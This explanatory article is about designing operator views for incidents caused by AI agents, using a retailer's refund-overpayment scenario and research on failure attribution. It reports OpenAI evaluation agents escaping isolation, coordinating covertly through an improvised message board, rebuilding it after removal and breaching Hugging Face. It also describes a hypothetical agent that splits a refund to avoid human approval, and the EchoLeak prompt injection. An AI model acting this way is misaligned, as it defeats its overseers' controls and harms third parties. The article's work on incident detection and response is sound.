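Every reading should show how long ago its source last confirmed it, rather than how long ago the screen refreshed. ParallelPilot's dashboard refreshes about every 2.5 seconds, but if an agent has written nothing for ten minutes, each refresh redraws information that is ten minutes old.

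A reading is stale when the true value may have changed enough to affect the operator's decision. At 7.5 overpayments a minute, a count that is two minutes old is probably 15 refunds and £1,800 too low, but the bank's cut-off time might stay reliable all day. The company should therefore set a separate age limit for each kind of reading, and keep stale values on the screen, marked as stale. ASP does this with an unreachable agent's last known task. Removing the task would hide a useful clue, and leaving it unmarked would imply that the agent was still working on it.

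"Unknown" should be a separate state with its own label and colour. For example, some of the 28 agents with no recorded overpayments may have received the outdated policy. If nobody has checked, the screen should show their policy version as unknown, not as normal. Under a similar rule in Efstathiou's draft, a manager must not treat the absence of expected evidence about an agent's actions as evidence of correct behaviour. Totals should also include unknowns. If only 35 of 40 agents are reporting, the screen should show "no errors from 35 agents, 5 unknown", because "no errors" alone would be misleading and wouldn't show the operator where to look.

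She will also look away to phone the bank or speak to a manager. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched agents in real time and relied on quick glances or a review at the end. The researchers suggest that this worked because the tasks were small, and warn that quick scans miss subtle errors in longer ones. A list of changes since she last looked would help the operator catch up. If she left at 09:20 and returned at 09:26, it might show 45 more excessive refunds and £5,400 more at risk. ASP numbers its updates so that a dashboard can request any it missed while disconnected. An operator view could use the same numbers to build this list.

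At 09:20 the panel might look like this:

| Item | Reading | Age of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | **Growing** | 10 seconds |
| Excessive refunds | 150, worth £18,000 above the limit | 10 seconds |
| Agents that have overpaid | 12, all running | 15 seconds |
| Other 28 agents | No overpayments found; policy version **unknown** | 10 seconds; never checked |
| Payments waiting for the bank | 126, all cancellable | 6 minutes, **stale** |
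| Since last viewed at 09:18 | 15 more excessive refunds, £1,800 | 10 seconds |
| Forecast for 10:00 | 450 excessive refunds, £54,000, at 7.5 a minute | Calculated from the count above |

The count of waiting payments is 54 too low because it dates from 09:14. (The agents have issued an average of 9 refunds a minute, of which 7.5 were excessive.)

The forecast assumes a steady rate of 7.5 refunds a minute, but that is the average since 09:00, and the problem may have spread since then. If 60 of the 150 refunds came in the last five minutes, the current rate is 12 a minute, which would give 630 refunds and £75,600 by 10:00. The view should use the recent rate when it clearly differs from the average, and show which rate it used. The forecast should also cover only a short period, because a forecast for the whole day would assume that nobody intervened for hours.

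A forecast can also change the operator's deadline. The 09:45 limit for starting cancellations allows 15 minutes for 150 payments, or 10 a minute, and leaves out any overpayments after 09:20. With *t* as the number of minutes after 09:20 at which she suspends refunds and begins cancelling, she has just enough time when:

t + (150 + 7.5t) / 10 = 40

The answer is about 14 minutes, so she would have to start by 09:34. If she suspended refunds at 09:20, she would have until 09:45. The panel should show both times. An operator who saw only 09:45 could spend 20 minutes investigating the cause while the agents kept paying refunds, and then find it was too late to cancel every payment.

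## Why it happened: showing causes and how certain they are

The live panel shows that the overpayments are continuing, but not whether the outdated refund policy or the 08:45 prompt change is causing them. The cause panel should show how well established each explanation is and the evidence for it.

### Trigger, contributing conditions and missing safeguard

The trigger is the event that sets the harm off. Contributing conditions are circumstances, already in place, that let the trigger do damage. A missing safeguard is a check that would have stopped the harm whatever the trigger was. If the outdated policy is to blame, the refund incident breaks down like this:

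| Role | In the refund incident |
|---|---|
| Trigger | At 09:00 the lookup tool began returning an outdated policy |
| Contributing conditions | The tool still had access to the old policy; the agents could issue refunds without approval |
| Missing safeguard | Nothing blocked a refund above the current limit |
| Last event before the harm | An agent asked the payment system to issue a refund |

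An operator who works backwards from a bad payment reaches the agent's request first. But that request was correct under the policy the agent had received, so changing how agents request payments would not help. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the general problem that the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how companies run online services, defines a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on. In its example, a new release of a payment service slowly fills the computer's memory. Payments slow down, the checkout keeps retrying them, and the extra traffic sets off an alert about delays. The root cause is the release, which the operator can undo, even though the retries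 come just before the alert. Zhao and colleagues add that several conditions may jointly produce an incident, so the panel needs room for more than one cause.

Always blaming the last step can look accurate. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that did this without reading the runs agreed with the official answer in 67% to 96% of cases. The rule benefited from how people had labelled the failures. In a set of customer-service runs, for instance, an agent that gave up had made no decisive mistake, so by convention people labelled the point where it gave up. On failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. Only 66 of the 596 failures in that set (11.1%) had such a step, so a cause panel must also be able to show "no single step found".

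### Which records tell causes apart

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors make an agent prone to fail, and contextual factors trigger the failure in a particular run. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, decides or acts, and they are the causes closest to the harm. The term doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person. The table shows the framework, with the refund incident added.

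| Group | What it includes | Records that help identify it | In the refund incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the standing prompt, the code around the model | Standing prompts, logs from the surrounding code, change logs | The 08:45 prompt change |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information the agent receives | Users' messages, outside information, tool versions and errors | The outdated policy |
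| Cognitive errors | Failures of observation, understanding, decision or action | The model's written reasoning, its responses and actions | None found: the agents followed the policy they received |

The records for cognitive errors are the least specific, because a model's reasoning and actions can also point to a system or contextual factor. The written reasoning also does not always match how the model reached its answer. An easy explanation such as "the agent misunderstood the policy" is therefore hard to test.

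Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. Public information suggests a factor in every group: the software did not filter the email, the email was malicious, and Copilot either mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them and complied anyway. Investigators would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning, which are not public, to tell which of those last two happened.

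The framework has no separate group for missing safeguards. A missing filter in the agent's own code is a system factor, while giving an agent more access than its task needs is a contextual factor. The operator view should therefore record each cause's role as well as its group. The operator can use the role to see what a repair would achieve and the group to find which records to open.

### How well software finds the faulty step

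Failure attribution means reading the record of a failed run and naming the agent and step responsible. In most benchmarks, the correct answer is the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from the origin, the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. Two readers can therefore name different steps and both be right, if one is looking for the decisive step and the other for the origin.

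*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) established the task of identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. It introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and reports best accuracies of 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step.

Results have since improved a great deal. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a much simpler program on labelled failures to rank steps by their wording.

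| Benchmark | Failures tested | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | Best in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | 184 natural | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro | 300 injected | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 injected | RecordRoute | – | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant | 218 natural | RecordRoute | – | 27.1% |

(DeFA's 85.4% covers the 89 runs that involved several agents.)

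RecordRoute's accuracy falls from 91% on injected failures to 27% on natural ones. *Who&When Pro* makes an injected failure by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs that failed because of the insertion. This gives the labels a firm basis, but it can also leave marks unrelated to how agents normally fail. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) showed that a simple classifier could find 95% to 100% of the faulty steps in two of the benchmark's agent systems by reading each step's reasoning in isolation. In one of those systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, models trained on the benchmark's labels lost 31 to 99 percentage points. Models not trained on those labels lost at most 9, so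 DeFA, which does not train on them, is probably less exposed to this problem.

The labels for natural failures have a different weakness, because experts can disagree about them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, measured agreement between its expert annotators before they discussed uncertain cases. Agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When a program is scored against such labels, some of its "errors" are probably steps that another expert would have accepted.

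Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid labels altogether. Their simulated agents do back-office work for an online retailer, including refunds for which they have to pick the current policy over an outdated one. A second model reads a failed run and replaces one action. The software restores the run to the moment before that action and lets the original agent continue five times. It also replays the agent's original action five times as a placebo, since an agent may succeed on a second try anyway:

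causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The placebo is important because replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. Of 13 frontier models tested on 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest, with a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. All 13 models failed to repair the same five failures. When Canale and Soulis forced one model to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points.

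A diagnosis that is off by one step can make the outcome worse. In one failure, eight models replaced an email to the customer at step 43, and the run then succeeded every time or nearly every time, compared with once in five with the original email. A ninth model chose the same step and succeeded in four of five runs. Another model changed the refund at step 42, and the run failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times in five with the agent's original refund.

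These results justify using attribution software to decide where the operator looks first, but not displaying a line such as "Root cause: step 16", which would be wrong nearly half the time even at DeFA's accuracy on Who&When. DeFA came within three steps of the labeled step in 71.7% of those runs, so the screen could show a short stretch of the run under the heading "possible starting point".

The operator's view also shouldn't turn a benchmark score into a confidence figure such as "53% likely", because the retailer's incidents may be much easier or harder to diagnose than the benchmark's. It also can't treat repeated diagnoses as independent evidence. If the retailer ran the same diagnostic software on all 150 excessive refunds, the software could make the same mistake 150 times. In the refund incident, the fault may also be in the lookup tool's data, and analyzing a single agent's steps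 wouldn't find it there.

### Four causal statuses

An explanation needs a label that changes as evidence arrives. The operator view can use four.

| Causal status | Meaning | Evidence that earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | It could explain the harm | Timing, a similar past incident, or an automated diagnosis |
| Supported | The records fit it better than at least one rival | A check on which the explanations predict different results |
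| Confirmed | Changing this factor alone changes the outcome | A valid replay or a controlled change |
| Ruled out | It can't account for the harm it was supposed to explain | The harm occurred without it, or removing it made no difference |

An explanation can also become less certain. If someone finds that a replay used the wrong version of the prompt, an explanation marked "confirmed" because of that replay should return to whatever status the remaining evidence supports.

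The strict test for "confirmed" follows Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), who argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reader of a finished transcript cannot tell what caused a failure from what happened alongside it. To establish a cause, someone has to restore the run at an intermediate point, change only the suspected part of what the agent sees, and let the same agent continue.

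The retailer could do this with one overpaid customer's conversation, using a test version of the payment system so that no money moves. It would restore the run to just before the agent read the policy, then continue it five times with the outdated policy and five times with the current one. Suppose the agent overpays in all five runs with the outdated policy and in none of the others. If the policy made no difference and the agent was going to overpay in five of the ten runs, the chance that those would be exactly the five with the outdated policy is 1 in 252. This result would confirm the cause for this conversation. Repeating the test on a few more conversations from different agents would show whether the same cause holds for the rest.

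A replay is only useful if it reproduces the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states from a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, using a fixed script instead of a model. Copies restored from the saved state diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of them when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem. The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the live run. The retailer should therefore first replay the conversation unchanged and check that the agent overpays as it did the first time.

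It is often simpler to change one thing and test the result. Once refunds are suspended, an engineer can correct one agent's policy, leave its prompt unchanged and send it a test request. If she also restores the old prompt before the test, a correct refund won't show which change mattered.

### When evidence is missing

Zhao and colleagues warn that a diagnostic system must represent missing observations explicitly. Otherwise the parts of a service that produce the most records look the most suspicious, simply because there is more evidence about them.

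In the refund incident, the prompt change is on record, but the lookup tool may have no change record and the default traces leave out the policy text. A screen that showed only the available evidence would therefore list one piece of evidence for the prompt as the cause and none for the policy. The screen should also show what evidence is missing for the policy explanation, so that the operator doesn't rule it out for lack of evidence.

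A missing record also can't rule out an explanation. For example, an agent with no recorded prompt version shouldn't count as one that never received the prompt change.

Zhao and colleagues also recommend recording, for each explanation, the evidence for and against it, the symptoms it leaves unexplained, and the observation that would best distinguish it from the alternatives. The last is the most useful to an operator with little time because she can act on it.

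### Separating the two explanations for the refunds

At 09:20 both explanations are suspected. Most of the overpaying agents have both the new prompt and the outdated policy, so they can't show which one is causing the overpayments. Agents that have only one of the two can help show this. The table lists what those agents would do in four possible scenarios.

| Agent has | Policy alone is to blame | Prompt alone is to blame | Both are needed | Either is enough |
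|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, outdated policy | Overpays | Pays correctly | Pays correctly | Overpays |
| New prompt, current policy | Pays correctly | Overpays | Pays correctly | Overpays |

The operator looks up the prompt version of each of the 12 overpaying agents and finds that two never received the new prompt, because they started work before 08:45 and load their instructions only when they start. Both did receive the outdated policy.

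This check eliminates the two middle columns. The prompt change can't have caused the whole incident, and the outdated policy can cause overpayments without it. But the new prompt might still cause overpayments by itself, so the panel should not mark it "ruled out" without showing which claim that covers.

| Explanation | Status | Evidence | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outdated policy caused the overpayments | **Supported** | All 12 agents received it, including two on the old prompt | Replay a refund with the current policy |
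| The prompt change caused all the overpayments | **Ruled out** | Two agents overpaid without it | None |
| The prompt change can also cause overpayments | **Suspected** | Ten of the 12 had the new prompt; policy version **unknown** for the other 28 agents | Find an agent with the new prompt and the current policy |

The third row is easy to overlook. If the new prompt also told agents to be generous, the overpayments could resume after the retailer corrected the policy and closed the incident. A single agent that had the new prompt and the current policy and still paid the right amounts would be evidence against this.

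The panel can display the missing safeguard before any of these checks are done, because the payment records already show that 150 refunds above the limit went through.

### Showing causal links instead of separate events

A table works for two explanations and a short chain of events, but longer runs may need a diagram. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who found that agents reported errors but rarely explained their causes. The logs showed separate symptoms, such as a failed command, and the users had to work out how they were connected.

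The researchers built VibeTrace, which draws a run as a graph. Each action is a node, lines connect it to the actions that follow from it, and failed actions are red. They asked 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Each person answered five questions using VibeTrace and five using the ordinary logs of OpenCode, the coding agent VibeTrace runs on.

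| Measure | Ordinary logs | VibeTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 95% |
| Average time per question | 99.7 seconds | 44.0 seconds |

Both differences were statistically significant. Those 56 seconds would matter to an operator, since the refund agents make about seven overpayments in that time. But VibeTrace also differs from the logs in its grouping, icons and colours, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the causal links. The participants chose from a list of answers, whereas an operator has to think of the possible causes herself. In the refund incident, no action failed, so no node would be red.

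One participant's own project shows why the links are useful. An agent had researched two interface designs but failed to produce the web page he wanted, and its run contained three errors. One, a limit on web searches, had no later effect. The other two, an overlong command and an invalid tool call, occurred because the agent had no tool for writing files. A list of errors would have given all three equal weight and left out the missing tool, because it was not an event.

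VibeTrace uses lines to show both sequence and causation. In an operator's view, a line from the prompt change to the overpayments could suggest a cause that nobody has established, as a list in time order could. The view should use plain lines for sequence and label each causal line with the status of the claim. Causal links inferred by a model should start as "suspected". So should the agent's own explanations, because self-reports are often incomplete and sometimes false.

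### Whether an operator needs the cause at all

Many incident responders would object that the operator should stop the damage first and leave causes to the engineers, and for some decisions they are right.

| Decision | If the policy is to blame | If the prompt is to blame | Does the cause matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend refunds on all 40 agents | Works | Works | No |
| Cancel the over-limit payments | Same list | Same list | No |
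| Suspend refunds on some agents | Those that received the outdated policy | Those with the new prompt | Yes |
| Repair the fault | Correct the policy in the lookup tool | Restore the old prompt | Yes |
| Restart refunds | Once lookups return the current policy | Once every agent has loaded the old prompt | Yes |

Waiting ten minutes for a replay to confirm the cause before suspending refunds would allow about 75 more overpayments, or £9,000. A model that explains failures well also won't necessarily be good at stopping them. Canale and Soulis had four models diagnose failed runs afterwards and supervise the same runs live, without knowing which would fail. Three did about equally well at both, but GPT-6.1 Sol's causal repair score fell from 45.2 points to 30.6 when it had to intervene live.

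The operator needs to know the cause sooner if they want to keep some agents working. Suspending only the agents with the new prompt would leave at least two of the 12 overpaying. The cause also matters when a response relieves the symptom without fixing the fault. In Zhao and colleagues' payment-service example, restarting the software clears its memory and may reduce the delays for a while, but the memory keeps filling up until someone reverses the release.

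The suspected cause can change even the operator's first response. If an intruder had planted the old policy in the lookup tool, suspending refunds would stop the overpayments but leave the intruder with access to the retailer's systems. A credible suspicion of a break-in is enough reason to revoke the tool's credentials, because a mistaken revocation would only briefly interrupt policy lookups. The panel should therefore keep showing any suspected cause that would call for a different response, even when the evidence for it is weak.

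## Why it matters: showing harm, reach and reversibility

The refund operator could know what caused the overpayments and still not know whether to pull the finance director out of a meeting. That depends on the incident's significance, meaning what it has damaged or may damage, how far it reaches, and whether anyone can undo it. The operator needs to know this early, while most of the damage is still only predicted.

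### The parts of significance

The panel can show significance as six parts, because each can change while the others stay the same.

| Part | What it covers | Refund incident at 09:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Damage so far | 150 excessive refunds, £18,000 above the limit; no money has left |
| Harm still possible | What could follow if nobody acts | £54,000 by 10:00 at the present rate |
| Reach | Systems and people the agents' permissions let them affect | 40 agents, each able to refund any customer with an order |
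| Reversibility | What the company can undo, and at what cost | It can cancel payments now; later it can only ask customers to return the money |
| Time left | When the harm becomes irreversible | The bank takes the payments at 10:00 |
| Other agents | Whether the same behaviour is likely elsewhere | The other 28 agents use the same lookup tool |

Reach depends on what the agents can do, which may be far more than they have done. In the refund incident, the agents are following a wrong rule, so their behaviour so far is a fair guide to what they will do next. If an intruder were controlling them, or they were working around their restrictions, the operator should instead plan for whatever their permissions allow.

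Reversibility depends on the kind of harm. A company can replace a stolen password within minutes, but it can't take back anything someone copied while the password worked. Even a reversible harm can be awkward to reverse. The retailer can cancel all 150 payments, but the agents have already told those customers that their refunds are on the way.

The last part treats an incident as evidence about agents that haven't yet done anything wrong. If the mistake came from a prompt, tool or model that other agents share, they will probably make it too, but a mistake caused by one customer's confusing message is little evidence about them.

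### Why one colour is too little, and why operators still need one rank

Suppose three incidents at the retailer are all marked red. The colour doesn't show how they differ or what the operator should do about each. The first is the refund incident, which she should stop within minutes. In the second, an agent has emailed 20 customers' addresses to the wrong person. That incident is over and nobody can reverse it, so the remaining work is to tell the customers. In the third, someone has noticed that an agent has permission to delete the order database, although it has never tried. No harm has been done, and the remedy is to remove the permission.

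Combining the six parts into a single score can hide a serious incident. If the company rates each part from 0 to 5 and multiplies the ratings, any incident that has not yet done harm scores zero, however dangerous it is. If the company averages the ratings, several mild ones can obscure an extreme one. For example, ratings of 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 average 1.7.

But the operator can only start with one incident, and a company needs some rule for whom to wake at night. The most useful basis for a rank is the cost of waiting:

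cost of waiting = loss if the operator starts later − loss if she starts now

If she suspends refunds at 09:20, she has time to cancel every excessive payment. If she spends 20 minutes on something else first, there will be 300 such payments by 09:40. At ten cancellations a minute, she can stop 200 of them before the bank's cut-off, and the other 100 will cost the retailer £12,000. She can cancel the duplicate supplier order any time until Friday, so she should deal with the refunds first.

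This calculation only works for harms that have a price. The company has to decide beforehand how to rank the rest, for example that possible injury always outranks money. The view can then show the deciding factor beside each rank, such as "1: cancellation window closing".

### What OpenAI's responders saw

Hugging Face later reconstructed the intrusion from its logs, and OpenAI describes what its own staff saw and did in an August 2026 technical report. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment designed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would measure the models' full ability.

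| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no incident response |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared software service as a message board and as a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
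| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity caused an outage of that service. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | The rebuilt service was running | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI did not notice | None |
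| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| July 20–21 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI | The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI disclosed its role |

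The responders on June 27 had identified the message board. But according to OpenAI, the people leading detection and response on July 5 and 6 did not know the board existed or recognize the significance of the agents' communication. They were dealing with what looked like a break-in to one service, and their repairs made sense for that problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that rebuilding the service also erased the message board as a side effect. The agents had set up a new one by July 8.

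The board let agents pool what they learned, so one agent that found a credential could pass it to hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An operator who assessed each run separately would have badly underestimated what the agents could do together.

On July 19, the first attempt to stop the runs came 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. According to OpenAI's timeline, 956 stored secrets were stolen from its own systems at 14:43, in the middle of that period. Staff did not immediately connect the alert to ExploitGym, so for part of that time they may not have known what to stop.

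OpenAI widened its response as it learned more about the incident. On July 20 it blocked ExploitGym from running. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all workloads that used the same family of research models, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. On July 29 it found one more version from that family still running, despite the reported shutdown. The last part of the panel, which covers what the behaviour suggests about other agents, would have lagged the other parts by six days.

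The known reach was still growing two months later. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties and was still reviewing past activity, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some of the newly found cases were what the company calls "agent spam", in which agents posted material on other organisations' websites. OpenAI also changed its description of the intrusion. It first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later as the work of models that used misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not intend) to solve hard tasks, according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page OpenAI keeps updating. A significance panel should therefore date its figures and label them "known so far", even after containment.

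In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. A panel that showed only the harm done would omit this potential for greater harm.

### What a better screen could have changed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. That fairly describes the company as a whole, but any one responder may have had only some of the warnings. To avoid judging the responders with hindsight, the table below separates what they could have entered in a significance panel on June 27 from what others knew or discovered later.

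| Part | Available to responders on June 27 | Known elsewhere, or discovered later |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Network scanning inside OpenAI | Agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before |
| Harm still possible | Hard to estimate: the agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards | They would compromise another company |
| Reach | A service that many research workloads used | Agents had reached the internet through it; an internal team had seen unauthorised internet access in May |
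| Other agents | Agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages | Agents had been doing this since May 12, during training |

Even the middle column contains a reason for concern, because it includes messages between agents that the test was supposed to isolate from one another. The scanning alone could pass for normal behaviour in a hacking test. If the panel had required an entry for "other agents", the responders would have had to record that the isolation had failed and that nobody knew how many agents were involved. They might then have stopped the run, or at least checked who controlled the service.

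The clearest opportunity came on July 5, when the company already had the June 27 finding on record. Both incidents involved the same service, so a screen listing earlier alerts about that service beside the new incident would have shown the message board to the leaders deciding what to repair. They might still have restarted the evaluations on July 7, but they would have known that rebuilding the service did not address the agents' tendency to communicate.

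Other failures lay beyond any screen:

- **Missing detection.** OpenAI had no alert that revealed the attack on Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. A screen can only mark such an area as unmonitored.
- **Slow controls.** OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company, which suggests that responders lacked a quick way to do so in July.
- **Priorities.** Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives they worried about inadequate monitoring of new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to come out on time. Those executives already had the warning, and a clearer panel would not have changed the release schedule.

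The June 27 decision is also hard to judge. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but the technical report doesn't give the number of similar alerts that staff investigated and correctly dismissed. If there were hundreds, the decision was an ordinary one that turned out badly, but it looks much worse if there were only two or three.

OpenAI's reforms deal with several of these problems. The company is writing severity levels based on what agents do, whether or not they have caused damage. Its examples of behaviour that may require escalation include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing another organisation's security controls. At least two of these match what the responders saw on June 27, before any known harm outside the company. OpenAI also plans to specify who may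 pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

OpenAI's new monitors read models' written reasoning and actions, and page staff at any hour about the most serious alerts. Under another new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On June 27, by contrast, the run continued because staff were unsure what was happening. If the new rule had covered the July 19 alert and staff had known which runs to pause, they would have paused them by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

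OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic. OpenAI says it used hindsight from this investigation to tune its retrospective monitoring to recognise the behaviour involved, and a monitor tuned to a known attack will probably do worse on the next one.

### Reporting deadlines

Some incidents also trigger legal reporting deadlines, which the panel should show beside the practical ones. The main rules specific to AI are in the European Union's AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026. Article 73 requires providers, the companies that develop a high-risk AI system or market it under their own name, to report serious incidents to the authorities. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment and credit scoring. A serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to death; serious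 harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

The time limits below come from the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), except for the last row, which reflects Article 55.

| Incident | When to report | Latest date after the company becomes aware |
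|---|---|---|
| Most serious incidents with a high-risk system | Once a causal link is established or reasonably likely | 15 days |
| A death | Once a causal link is established or suspected | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries | Immediately | 2 days |
| Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Without undue delay | No fixed number of days in the Act |

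The middle column connects the clock to the cause panel. For a death, an explanation marked "suspected" is enough to require a report. For most other incidents, the explanation must be reasonably likely, which is closer to "supported". An unfinished investigation doesn't justify waiting, because the Act allows a company to file an incomplete first report followed by a full one.

Reports normally go to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. If the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report usually goes to the EU's AI Office (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

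According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the reporting duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone it. But the amendment delayed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems already on the market by then fall under the Act's high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, except for systems for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. Few companies are therefore likely to face an Article 73 deadline before December 2027.

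The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 under *Article 113*, with fines for providers of these models possible a year later. They bind the developer of a model, so they would apply to a company like OpenAI and not to a retailer that builds agents on OpenAI's models.

The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 in September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the 2026 amendment.

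The reporting clock starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, and people may later dispute that date. In a case like OpenAI's, someone could argue for June 27, July 19 or July 20, so the view should record who learned what, and when. The Act also requires a provider investigating a reported incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. An engineer who wants to test an old prompt should therefore use a copy of the system.

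A refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, so at 09:20 the panel can show "No AI Act deadline expected; legal team to confirm". The operator shouldn't have to work that out herself with 40 minutes left.

### A severity statement for the refunds

The panel can put all this in a short statement:

> **This incident is ranked 1, and its cancellation window is closing.** Twelve agents have issued 150 refunds above the limit, exceeding it by £18,000 in total. No money has left. If nobody acts, the excess at 10:00 will be between £18,000 and £138,000, or £54,000 at the present rate. The operator can still cancel every excessive payment if refunds are suspended by 09:34, or by 09:27 if all 40 agents are affected. The policy version is unknown for 28 agents. No AI Act deadline is expected.

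The low end of the range applies if the overpayments stop by themselves, and the high end applies if all 40 agents immediately begin to overpay at the same pace as the first 12. Twelve agents make 7.5 overpayments a minute, so 40 would make 25, or another 1,000 by 10:00. With the existing 150, that would be 1,150 overpayments at £120 each, or £138,000.

The same assumption produces the earlier deadline. At 25 overpayments a minute instead of 7.5, the live panel calculates that the operator has about 7 minutes, instead of 14, to suspend refunds.

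The range describes scenarios, without a probability. The true figure could fall outside it, for example if customers began claiming for more expensive goods. The estimate needs to be precise enough for the decision, and this one is, because suspending refunds is the right response at either end. If the right response differed between the two ends, the panel should name the fact that would narrow the range, which here is the policy version of the other 28 agents. If all of them have the current policy and keep receiving it, the high end falls to about £54,000.

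### A near miss

A severity statement also has to be useful for an incident that costs nothing. Suppose a month later the retailer requires a person to approve any refund above £200. An agent that needs to refund a customer £600 issues three refunds of £200 instead, so no approval request appears. The payments fail because the customer has closed the bank account.

| Part | Near miss |
|---|---|
| Harm done | None |
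| Harm still possible | Any large refund could avoid approval in the same way |
| Reach | 40 agents, with no limit on the number of refunds per customer |
| Reversibility | The retailer can cancel payments until the next bank batch |
| Time left | Unknown until someone checks for other split refunds |
| Other agents | All 40 have the same model, prompt and tools |

A colour based on money lost would be green. The statement might read: "No money was lost. An agent avoided the approval rule, and the payments failed only by chance. Other agents may be doing the same. Search today's refunds before the next bank batch."

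The words "only by chance" exclude cases where a safeguard prevented the harm. If the payment system had recognised the three refunds as one and blocked them, the retailer would have learned that its safeguard worked, and a developer could look into the agent's behaviour later. Instead, the refunds failed because the customer's bank account was closed, and the next customer's will probably be open. Ranking near misses highly would not flood the queue, because safeguards account for most blocked actions, and those can stay low in the queue unless one agent keeps trying.

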